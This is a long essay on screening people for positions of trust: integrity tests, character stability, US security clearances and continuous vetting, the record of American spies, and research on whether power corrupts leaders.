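Some evidence suggests that integrity tests work outside low-paid jobs. Ones and colleagues found a validity of 0.68 for misconduct in the most complex jobs, compared with 0.43 in the simplest. They suggested that people in complex jobs have less supervision and so more chances to misbehave, which makes their misconduct easier to measure. But only 21 coefficients, covering 2,246 people, came from such jobs, and most studies gave too little information to classify the job.

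Different kinds of misconduct also seem to have different causes. In *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (2026), Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to workers recruited online and asked them about eleven types of misconduct. Most of the researchers work for the company that sells the questionnaires. Impulsive, attention-seeking people were more likely to report open misconduct, such as theft or fights, while poor attendance and sloppy work were more closely associated with anxiety and a lack of discipline. If theft and lateness have different causes, a test that predicts lateness may not help identify an insider, someone with authorised access who could use it to do harm.

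Integrity tests mostly measure conscientiousness, which makes people less likely to steal on impulse or miss work. Boudreaux and colleagues cite research in which it has a correlation of −0.37 with misconduct at work. But conscientiousness concerns how people pursue their aims, and a conscientious person with a bad aim may do more damage than a lazy person with the same aim. It could even help a traitor, since a spy who photographs documents every week for ten years without making a mistake must be careful, patient and self-controlled.

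### How stable is character?

All these tests assume that people who are honest in one setting will be honest in others. Sackett questions this by asking whether you would take $20 from a friend's wallet in a locker room or from a cash drawer at work. Sackett also asks whether you would keep $20 if a cash machine paid out too much, a shop assistant gave you too much change, or you found it in a wallet on the street. Many people who would never steal from a friend might hesitate over whether to keep the extra money from the cash machine.

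Situationists, a school of psychologists and philosophers, think that how people behave depends heavily on the situation. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another, and the average correlation between two tests was only a little above 0.2. Walter Mischel, a psychologist then at Stanford, argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that personality measures seldom correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. Most of the correlations between integrity test scores and employers' records are lower than that.

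In the most famous example, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which they didn't know were fake. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of the 40 men continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts. Far fewer obeyed when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Most of the men who reached 450 volts were probably not unusually cruel, and a questionnaire about their honesty probably would not have predicted what they did.

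The philosopher John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that few people are honest or brave in all situations, though they may have narrower traits that are reliable in familiar circumstances. A bookkeeper might keep honest accounts but lie to his wife. If Doris is right, a candidate's good record in junior posts is evidence of how he would behave in other junior posts, but only weak evidence of how he would behave in a post that nobody supervises.

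Situationism can be overstated. Fourteen of Milgram's men refused to go on, though they were in the same situation as the men who obeyed. Sackett regards situational explanations and explanations based on individual differences as compatible. The situation affects how many people misbehave, and differences between people affect which ones do. In the research on workplace theft, for instance, employees stole more when they thought their employer was unfair, but many people with the same employer did not steal.

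The best-known statistical reply came from Seymour Epstein, another American psychologist, in 1979. He argued that watching someone on one occasion is like marking an exam with one question, and that behaviour becomes much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions. Suppose that people's honesty on any one occasion has a correlation of r with their honesty on any other. The correlation between their average over n occasions and their average over another n is then

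nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between behavior on two single occasions is 0.2, as it roughly was for the schoolchildren, the correlation between average behavior over 25 occasions and over another 25 is 0.86. By that measure character is quite stable, and someone who has usually been honest will probably go on being honest most of the time.

But averaging helps much less in predicting a single decision. The correlation between an average over n occasions and one new occasion is r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 0.42 for 25 occasions. A longer record can never raise this correlation above the square root of r, or about 0.45 in this example. A long record is therefore a better guide to whether a president will usually tell the truth than to whether she will give up office after losing an election. The formula, like the rule of three, also holds only if the new occasion is like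 the old ones.

### Better traits and better witnesses

Psychologists might do better by measuring honesty-humility, which sounds more like a description of motives than conscientiousness does. Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton's HEXACO model of personality adds this trait to the five that most psychologists use. People who score highly on it describe themselves as sincere, fair, modest and uninterested in wealth or status. But when Laginess compared several accounts of what integrity tests measure, the results supported conscientiousness, alone or with other standard traits, more than honesty-humility.

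Honesty-humility predicts some real dishonesty. Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler ran experiments in which volunteers tossed a coin or rolled a die in private and could win money by lying about the result. The experimenters could not tell who had lied, but they could compare the reported wins with the number expected by chance. People who scored low on honesty-humility cheated more. This is useful evidence because nobody was watching, but the sums were small. The volunteers also had no reason to fake the questionnaire, whereas an applicant for a powerful post would have good reason to claim to be modest and indifferent to status.

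Other people's opinions of a candidate are harder to fake than the candidate's own answers. In 2010 Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones pooled studies in which people rated the personality of someone they knew. These ratings predicted job performance better than people's ratings of themselves. Acquaintances have seen the person tired, angry and under pressure, and several of them together have seen the person in far more situations than a test could cover.

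Acquaintances can still misjudge a candidate's motives, as King Lear misjudged his daughters after knowing them all their lives. A candidate's superiors may have seen only his best behaviour, and the friends he names as referees may be loyal to him rather than to the public. Former subordinates are probably better witnesses, because he had some power over them and less need to impress them, but they too knew him only while he had superiors of his own.

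## How well have security clearances worked?

A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see secret information. In the United States, investigators first collect much of the evidence that written tests leave out, including court and bank records and the opinions of colleagues and neighbours. Researchers have also kept a public record of Americans who spied, most of whom held clearances when they began, so we can examine what the investigators missed.

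### From questionnaire to decision

An applicant first fills out a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Many questions cover the past seven or ten years. Lying on the form is a crime, and people lose clearances for hiding things that would not have disqualified them.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates most applicants. It mainly checks records for a Secret clearance, but for Top Secret, the level above, investigators normally also interview the applicant and people who know them. Overbaugh (2026), then the agency's acting director, reported 426,400 investigations at the Secret level and 142,800 at Top Secret in the 2025 financial year in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*.

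An official called an adjudicator then compares the results with thirteen guidelines in a directive, SEAD 4, which took effect in 2017. Three concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and preference for another country. The other ten cover money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, sexual behaviour, crime, personal conduct, outside activities, use of computers and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that can outweigh them, so debts from a hospital bill count for less than debts from gambling. The adjudicator must consider the whole person, including how serious and recent any misconduct was and whether it is likely to happen again, and resolve doubts in favour of national security.

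Even the allegiance guideline mostly covers conduct, such as joining a group that wants to overthrow the government by force. The other guidelines largely cover habits and ties that might make someone careless or vulnerable to bribery or blackmail. A candidate who wants access in order to misuse it, but who pays every bill and has no known foreign friends, can satisfy all thirteen guidelines.

People who are denied a clearance can appeal. An employee of a defence contractor, for example, receives written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, described 627 appeal cases that the Defense Department's appeals office published in one year. Money problems were more common than all other issues combined, and the office upheld most of the denials. The drug cases usually involved people who had not disclosed their drug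 use, or who planned to keep using marijuana because their state allowed it.

### How many people pass

Public figures on clearances are patchy. Security Magazine put the number of people with clearances in 2011 at 4.86 million, of whom 1.4 million were cleared for Top Secret. DCSA (2025) counted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under automated monitoring, but some of them have no clearance. Many people with clearances also see no secrets, which is why ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* separates those who have access from those who are only eligible for it. (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

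Few people seem to fail security vetting. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports that the Defense Department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in the 2021 financial year and denied or revoked 1,810, or 0.22%. Some of those cases were not about clearances.

Some intelligence agencies have reported much higher denial rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) gives rates of 9.2% at the National Security Agency, 6.5% at the CIA and 0.1% at the FBI. According to the official report behind these figures, agencies count denials differently. The FBI's figure may be so low because it does not record a clearance denial when it rejects a job applicant.

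Other official figures are also doubtful. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the data seven agencies had submitted about their clearance work and found more than 60% of it unreliable.

### Continuous vetting and AI

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every five or ten years, depending on the level. A clerk could go bankrupt, get arrested or start spying soon after one review and not face another for years. In 2018 officials began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces these reviews with continuous vetting, or automated checks of a cleared person's records throughout their service.

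The change was well advanced by mid-2026. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions, and continuous vetting covered 78% of the workforce it is due to cover by 2028. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of the reform. The council still rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late. GAO (2026) told Congress that the computer system behind the reform was originally due in 2019, and Overbaugh expected the full transition to take until the 2028 financial year.

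An alert is useful only if someone follows it up. DCSA's backlog of background investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter of 2026, and the council gave work on alerts as one reason. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that companies had complained and wanted data on how the agency handles the alerts.

DCSA also uses AI to speed up its checks. An official described AI making "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). In its strategic plan, the agency promises that "people will own every trust decision" (ClearanceJobs, *DCSA's New Strategic Plan Puts Delivery Deadlines on Security Clearance Modernization*, 2026). But 39 agencies already use software that decides simpler vetting cases without a manual review. Even when a person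 makes the final decision, that decision may depend heavily on which facts the software selected.

Faster checks using AI will probably catch more people whose lives are visibly going wrong. They are much less likely to catch someone who copies documents at work but pays the mortgage on time, because they use the same kinds of records that investigators have always used.

### The Americans who spied

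*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. They include leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws. A few were never convicted, usually because they defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors. Herbig wrote the study for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Pentagon set up after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy spy whose handlers had warned him to avoid polygraphs.

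When they began, 138 of them held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other 9 is unknown. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets, and 12 used secrets they remembered or had kept from when they had access themselves.

Of the 207 people in these cases, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. Teaching employees to recognise an approach from a foreign agent could therefore have helped in only about a quarter of the cases.

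Herbig's team chose a main motive for each person, relying mostly on press reports, court documents and books. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States, and "ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover or friend.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
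| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Many people had more than one motive. Money made up 45% of the motives recorded for those who began in the 1980s, but 28% for those who began later. The share for divided loyalties rose from 14% to 22%. Part of the change comes from the wider range of offences in the later cases. People who have been caught may also give flattering accounts of their motives.

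Among the people who began spying after 1989, 68% received no payment, although some of them were unpaid only because investigators caught them before they were paid. If the trend toward unpaid spying is real, it is a problem for a system that relies so much on financial records, because continuous vetting is more likely to notice a spy who suddenly becomes rich than one who works for free out of conviction.

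### Did they turn after they were cleared?

Very few spies seem to have sought a clearance in order to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, reached this conclusion from an earlier set of 150 cases and recommended more effort to reassess people who already have access. The later cases fit that advice. Of the spies who began after 1989, 51% were at least 40 when they started, so many had probably worked honestly for years.

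Trouble at home or with money often came first. Herbig's 2017 study lists problems that people had in the six months before they began.

| Problem or change | People, of 209 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
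| Move to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| New partner | 10 | 5% |
| Living apart from a partner | 8 | 4% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Radically different behaviour | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

Some people appear in several rows. The trigger seems to have been an immediate financial crisis for 16 people and a conflict at work or in private life for another 16 entries. Herbig describes a pattern in which tension builds for months until something fairly small, such as one more lawyer's bill during a divorce, makes spying look like a solution.

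The true figures may be higher, because much of the information is missing. But the study has no comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom also get divorced or fall into debt. If 10% of all people with clearances have trouble with debt, and 33% of spies do, then people with debt trouble are about three times as likely to spy as the average clearance holder, but their risk is still tiny. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of their spies had shown at least one of the problems listed in the adjudicative guidelines of the time. They concluded that such problems are too common, and spying too rare, for the guidelines alone to predict who will spy.

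Nobody can say how many of the 138 were loyal when the government cleared them and changed afterwards, because the files show when someone first acted, not when they became willing to. A clerk who sells secrets after a divorce may have been devoted to his country until he needed money, or he may never have cared much about it and had no reason to sell anything before. An investigator would have found the same clean record in either case.

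This difference limits how much better ways to read people's minds could help. A perfect test of motives could expose the clerk who never cared, if he knew that about himself, but it would correctly pass the clerk who was loyal when tested and sold the secrets later.

A few people were disloyal from the start. Cuba's intelligence service recruited Walter Kendall Myers in the late 1970s and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for about 30 years.

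### Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He was drinking heavily and a divorce had left him short of money. The Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. While earning less than $70,000 a year, he bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work. He said his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and the CIA took years to check the story properly. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

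Ames's case suggests that better monitoring of money would help, but Robert Hanssen of the FBI looked much more respectable than Ames. He was a churchgoing father of six who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The FBI never polygraphed him in that time, and its reinvestigations of him were superficial. In 1990 his brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen had unexplained cash and might be a spy, but the FBI did not follow this up.

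Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. A fellow student, Marta Velazquez, had recruited her the year before. The two women travelled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraph tests. Montes became the agency's top analyst on Cuba and later passed a real polygraph test. She acted out of conviction, lived modestly and took almost no money, so her finances held little evidence of spying. When she was arrested in 2001, she had been reporting to Cuba for about 17 years.

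Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, gave far more warning. His high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and racist threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms licence because of this. He still received a Top Secret clearance, and in 2022 he began sharing classified documents with friends on Discord, an online chat service. Supervisors caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and twice told him to stop. An Air Force investigation later found that some people who knew about these incidents had deliberately not reported them in full. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

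Other people had noticed something wrong about Hanssen and Teixeira. The same was true of Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant in West Germany who sold war plans to Hungary for more than $1 million. Camp (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, writes that Conrad invited at least four Army colleagues to join an illegal moneymaking scheme, and none of them reported him. One explained that he thought "Old Clyde had something going", as nearly everyone else in the army did at that time.

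Such silence is common. Herbig cites a survey in which half the public said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and half said they would first try to talk the person out of it. In later research, people said they would report something serious and clearly related to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but were less willing to report drinking or marital problems.

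Sims (2015), in *Unauthorized Disclosure*, found that 10 of 11 well-known spies and leakers were disgruntled, and urged managers to watch for changes in attitude. This could help managers who know their staff well, but it would also produce many false alarms, because large organisations have many disgruntled people who would never betray them.

### The rate of known betrayal

Herbig's figures allow a rough estimate of how often people with clearances have betrayed that trust and been publicly identified. Between 1990 and 2015, 37 people began to commit offences while they held a clearance, or about 1.4 a year. If between 3 and 5 million people held clearances at any one time, the chance that someone would offend during 20 years with a clearance was between about 1 in 105,000 and 1 in 176,000. In the 1980s, 50 people began, which would give a chance of 1 in 40,000 over 20 years if 4 million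 people held clearances.

These rates are far below a trust threshold of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, even if nine spies in ten went undetected. Such low rates also make it hard to find spies by testing everyone. In the National Research Council's example, the strict polygraph setting flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches. If 1 employee in 100,000 were a spy, it would flag about 20,000.

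A low rate of known betrayal does not prove that vetting works, because it leaves out spies who haven't been caught and cases the government has kept secret. The rate also depends on law and prosecution policy. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of a threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute. The share of known offenders who spied for five years or more fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began after 1989, but this could be misleading because the figures would leave out a spy who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015. At least six known spies passed a security review and kept their clearances while they were spying.

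Nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done, either, so, as Sims notes, nobody can count the spies whom vetting kept out. The Defense Department's low denial rate suggests that rejection alone may not have kept out many. At a denial rate of 0.22%, rejection halves the number of spies only if the people rejected are about 460 times as likely to spy as those accepted. At 8.5%, a rate the CIA once reported, they would need to be only about 11 times as likely. An agency could learn what rejected applicants would have done by clearing some of the people it would normally reject and tracking them for years. One employer did something similar when it hired thousands of people regardless of their scores on an integrity test, but an agency is unlikely to take that risk with state secrets.

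Vetting may do more good by discouraging people than by rejecting them. Some would-be spies probably never apply because they expect investigators to talk to their friends and look at their bank accounts. Others get a clearance but are too afraid of prison to misuse it. Of the offenders Herbig studied who began after 1989, only 4% received no prison sentence. Such deterrence could be very valuable to a government but, like fear of the polygraph, it doesn't change people's motives.

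Most people with clearances also have little chance to do serious damage. They are supposed to see only the secrets they need for their work, and many see nothing that a foreign government would pay much for. If all the known offenders came from the 1% of cleared people with the most valuable secrets and the best opportunities, the chance of known betrayal within that group would be between about 1 in 1,050 and 1 in 1,760 over 20 years. That is close to the 0.1% threshold, even without counting offenders who were never caught. All of these people also had to worry about superiors, colleagues and courts.

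### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The US armed forces have a stricter system for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, these people need a clearance, a medical evaluation and a commander's judgement that they are fit for the work. The commander keeps reviewing them, and can take them off nuclear duty because of a new prescription, heavy drinking, or a divorce or bereavement that seems to be affecting them. They must also report changes in their own health and worrying behaviour by others. Many of those removed return to duty once the problem has passed.

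In the late 1970s the programme covered nearly 120,000 people, and commanders permanently removed about 5,000 of them a year, or roughly 4%. Drug abuse was one of the main reasons. By comparison, the CIA reported revoking 0.6% of clearances in 2014. At 4% a year, about a third of a group would be removed within ten years, though all of them had been judged reliable at the start.

The two rates are not strictly comparable, because losing a nuclear assignment is usually less serious than losing a clearance. The lower stakes are also an advantage of the programme, because a commander can take a grieving sergeant off duty for a month without having to decide whether he is a traitor, and a mistake does little harm. The programme suits people who change, because it treats reliability as something anyone can lose.

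The programme's removal rate is still not evidence that it has prevented a betrayal, since nobody knows what the people it removed would have done. The programme also gives people a reason to hide their problems. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating and not reported it. All of them were in the programme, but the Air Force learned of the cheating only through a separate investigation into drugs.

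The programme covers the officers who would carry out an order to launch nuclear weapons, but not the president, who alone can give one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

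## Does holding power change people?

The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program accounts for officers becoming unreliable through illness, drink or grief, but not through power itself. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

His remark could mean that power changes people's motives. A councillor who wants better schools becomes mayor, spends ten years among people who flatter her, and ends up caring mainly about staying in office. It could also mean that power reveals motives people already had. Another councillor always wanted to give public contracts to his relatives, and as mayor he finally can. The two careers may look the same to voters. But the first councillor would have passed even a perfect test of her motives before she became mayor, because they had not yet changed.

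Sturm and Antonakis (2013) write in their research review, *Interpersonal Power*, that power seems able to change people profoundly but also leaves them freer to express themselves.

### How power could affect behaviour

The most influential theory comes from a 2003 paper by the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. It holds that people with little power tend to feel anxious and hold back, because others can punish them and they have to watch for threats. People with more power have less to fear and more to gain, so they pay more attention to rewards, feel better, rely on quicker judgements and act more freely. The theory mostly fits the claim that power reveals motives, because people who lose an inhibition do what they already wanted to do.

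An older experiment suggests how power might alter motives. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had students manage workers in a simulated business. Some managers could raise or cut pay and dismiss workers, while others could only give instructions and encouragement. The workers did not exist, and their output was the same for every manager. Managers with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work, and were less keen to meet them. They also tended to credit the workers' efforts to their own use of power. Kipnis thought that a manager who believes people work only because he pays or threatens them will respect them less, and may then find it easier to exploit them.

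The students did not choose which kind of manager to be, so the difference did not arise because power-hungry people sought the stronger role. But managers with more ways to influence workers would use them more often, and believing that a pay rise made someone work harder is not a sign of corruption. The experiment showed a change in how managers saw other people, which is one way motives could begin to change.

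*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) tested Keltner's theory on results from 432 manuscripts and 269,534 participants and found that it held up well. Power increased boldness and attention to rewards more than it reduced caution and attention to threats, and it affected behaviour mostly through people's emotions. *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), which combined 154 studies, notes that some findings contradict the theory.

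Sabey's *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) compares power to caffeine, saying that it strengthens tendencies people already have. Research links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression and sexual harassment. The analysis does not fully support this comparison, because it covered attention, thought, emotion and behaviour but did not establish whether people still wanted the same things once they had power.

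### The trouble with remembering power

In many of the experiments behind such theories, researchers had volunteers write about past experiences instead of giving any of them power. Some wrote about a time when they had power over someone, while others wrote about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary day. Then everyone did the same task. In a well-known early example, people who had recalled having power were more likely to move a fan that was blowing cold air in their faces.

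With this method, volunteers can easily guess what the experiment is about. After writing about power, they may act as they think powerful people should, which psychologists call a demand effect. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which more than half of the manipulations relied on recall, role play or similar techniques.

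Khademi and colleagues compared the recall method with real control over other people's rewards, using about 1,600 online workers. To test real control, they had one person distribute five lottery tickets among five strangers, without keeping any, while another person only watched. Some participants were also asked how powerful they felt, a common check that the method has worked. The researchers later offered a small bonus for picking out what the study was about. Among participants who had recalled power and answered the question about feeling powerful, 46% identified the hypothesis, compared with 7% of those who had distributed tickets or watched and had not answered that question.

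One study tested the hypothesis that power makes people take more risks. Participants rated their own willingness to take risks, then did two tasks that affected their pay. In one, they pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it burst. In the other, they chose between a lottery and a guaranteed sum. Power raised participants' ratings of their willingness to take risks by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on their choices in either task.

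Demand effects could explain that pattern, but Khademi and colleagues did not prove this. The effect on self-ratings was too small for them to tell whether it differed between the two methods. Handing out tickets to strangers is also a weak form of power, and people who could not keep any of the tickets faced no temptation.

The recall method has also failed some direct tests. An earlier study found that remembering power improved people's golf putting and darts by about 0.7 standard deviations. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested this on 603 people, using golf and other tasks, and found an effect of 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated another experiment with 295 people instead of the original 113. The effect on bold behaviour did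 not reappear, and an effect on stereotyping reappeared only in part and was much smaller.

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, who use the method themselves, defended it in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), arguing that recalling a time when one had power has an effect if the memory comes easily. They asked 100 people how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Recalling power had no significant effect overall, but it made speeding seem more acceptable to people who found the memory easy to retrieve, and perhaps less acceptable to those who found it hard. That could explain some failed replications. But people who easily remember having power may differ in other ways, such as having had more of it, and approving of speeding in a survey is very different from abusing an office.

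### Leaders who could take real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave people a small amount of real power and a reason to misuse it. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 162 Swiss business students to be leaders and other students in the room to be their followers. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money, and the followers had no say.

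By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 so that the follower lost 60. Bendahan and colleagues called the second choice antisocial because it left the group poorer. Leaders had either one or three followers, and some had an additional "very antisocial" option, which gave them 150 extra points while their followers lost 180 in total. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would choose either antisocial option.

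| Options available | One follower | Three followers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 39% | 61% |
| Four, including the very antisocial one | 59% | 78% |

The second experiment lasted longer, and leaders learned what others expected of them. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the antisocial option, and Bendahan and colleagues announced the result. The 168 leaders then made five decisions in each of three stages. They all began with one follower and three options. Of these leaders, 72 were randomly chosen to receive two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

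Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of making an antisocial choice in all five rounds rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. Among the others it stayed at about 14%.

Asking these leaders about their principles would have been a poor way to vet them. Of the 72 who gained power, 67 had said beforehand that a responsible leader should not choose the antisocial option. After gaining power, 54 of those 67 chose an antisocial option at least once. Of the 94 leaders who had given the same kind of answer but gained no power, 50 also chose one at least once.

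### Did the leaders' motives change?

The random assignment makes this good evidence that power changed what the leaders did. It is weaker evidence that power changed what they wanted, because gaining power also changed the choices they had.

In Bendahan and colleagues' model, a leader gains *l* from each extra unit taken and suffers discomfort λ for each unit beyond what others accept. The leader breaks the norm only if *l* is greater than λ. Because gain and discomfort grow in proportion, a bigger version of the same bad option should not tempt anyone who would refuse the smaller one. They therefore assume that power reduces λ, so powerful people feel less discomfort about the same act.

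But some of the discomfort may come from breaking the norm at all, whatever the amount. Suppose this fixed discomfort is as bad for one leader as losing 100 points. She will refuse to cheat for 50 points and agree to cheat for 150, though her motives and scruples are the same both times. She resembles the cashier who leaves the till alone for twelve years because he is waiting for the vault to open. Most of the increase in the second experiment came in the third stage, when the largest possible gain tripled.

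The extra followers did not increase what a leader could gain, but they did spread the harm. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, whereas three followers lost 20 each. People who dislike badly hurting any one person might find it easier to take the points when they have three followers, again without any change in motive.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence of a change in the leaders themselves. The researchers also varied the number of followers and options in a game with real money, but they measured leaders' moral reasoning as well. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning. Leaders with more options acted more selfishly, but the change in reasoning did not explain this. The researchers concluded that moral reasoning is not a stable process, and found only suggestive evidence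 that its decline led to selfish behaviour. If they are right, a candidate could reason well about ethics in an interview and worse after taking charge of more people. It is unknown whether such a change would last beyond the experiment.

### Do good people resist?

If power only strengthens existing tendencies, it should make decent people behave better. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found this in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They looked at moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behavior in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behavior in people with a strong one. It seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and the others less alert.

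Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty gave leaders less protection against being changed by power. Several weeks before the second experiment, the leaders filled in a personality questionnaire that included the honesty scale of the HEXACO model. Leaders with higher honesty scores made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but the scores did not predict who would resist the effects of gaining power. An organisation that chose its leaders by this test would have begun with better behaviour, but that behaviour could still have worsened.

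The two findings may be compatible. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and feeling powerful differs from having a profitable way to cheat. Bendahan and colleagues also gave extra power to only 72 leaders, so they could have missed a modest protective effect. They found that power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but power also made leaders with low testosterone behave worse. The finding needs repeating in a larger group before anyone uses it to choose leaders.

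Power may also strengthen whatever a person happens to be thinking. In *Power can increase but also decrease cheating*, Lamprinakos, Santos and colleagues had students list either positive or negative thoughts about cheating. According to their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the students then recalled having high or low power and reported whether they intended to cheat on their partners. Feeling powerful increased the intention in students who had listed positive thoughts and reduced it in those who had listed negative ones. The study has the same weaknesses as others that rely on recall. But if the result is right, a leader's behaviour could depend partly on what advisers said that morning, which no test before appointment could measure.

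### How large is the effect?

Reviews that combine many experiments do not agree on a simple answer. Zhang and Wei (2023) pooled 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved more ethically. Such an association cannot show whether the power or the behavior came first unless researchers assigned the power.

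Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, looked at whether briefly making people feel powerful affects how much they help, donate or cooperate. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, they found no significant effect overall. But generosity rose a lot in some experiments and fell a lot in others.

Some research points the other way. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves. This may be because they have more to gain from impressing others. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that giving people power increased unselfish behaviour more than giving them status did, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Wei's results.

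It is fairly certain that people with real discretion and a profitable way to abuse it will abuse it more often than people without them. In the Swiss experiments, this kind of power doubled the chance of an antisocial choice, from 39% to 78%. The evidence that merely feeling powerful makes people worse is much weaker, and nobody has reliably estimated how often power turns good motives into bad ones.

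### Politicians who barely won

Comparing politicians with ordinary citizens cannot show whether power changes people, because politicians may have been different before they took office. Comparing the winners and losers of close elections reduces this problem. When a few hundred votes separate two candidates, chance largely decides who wins, so winners and losers should be alike on average in honesty and ambition.

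Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) applied this idea to state politicians in India, where candidates must publish what they own, in *The Private Returns to Public Office*. They compared winners and runners-up who stood again at the next election and so declared their assets twice. The winners' wealth grew faster, including in very close races, and the gains were concentrated among those who became ministers. Declared assets probably leave out some corrupt income, and they include legal gains, such as those from a successful investment.

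In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared the wealth at death of British candidates who narrowly won or lost seats in Parliament after the Second World War. Conservatives who won died considerably richer than those who lost, apparently because their seats helped them get outside jobs such as directorships. Labour candidates gained no clear financial benefit from winning. The same kind of office affected people differently depending on their opportunities, and perhaps on their ideas about what an MP should do.

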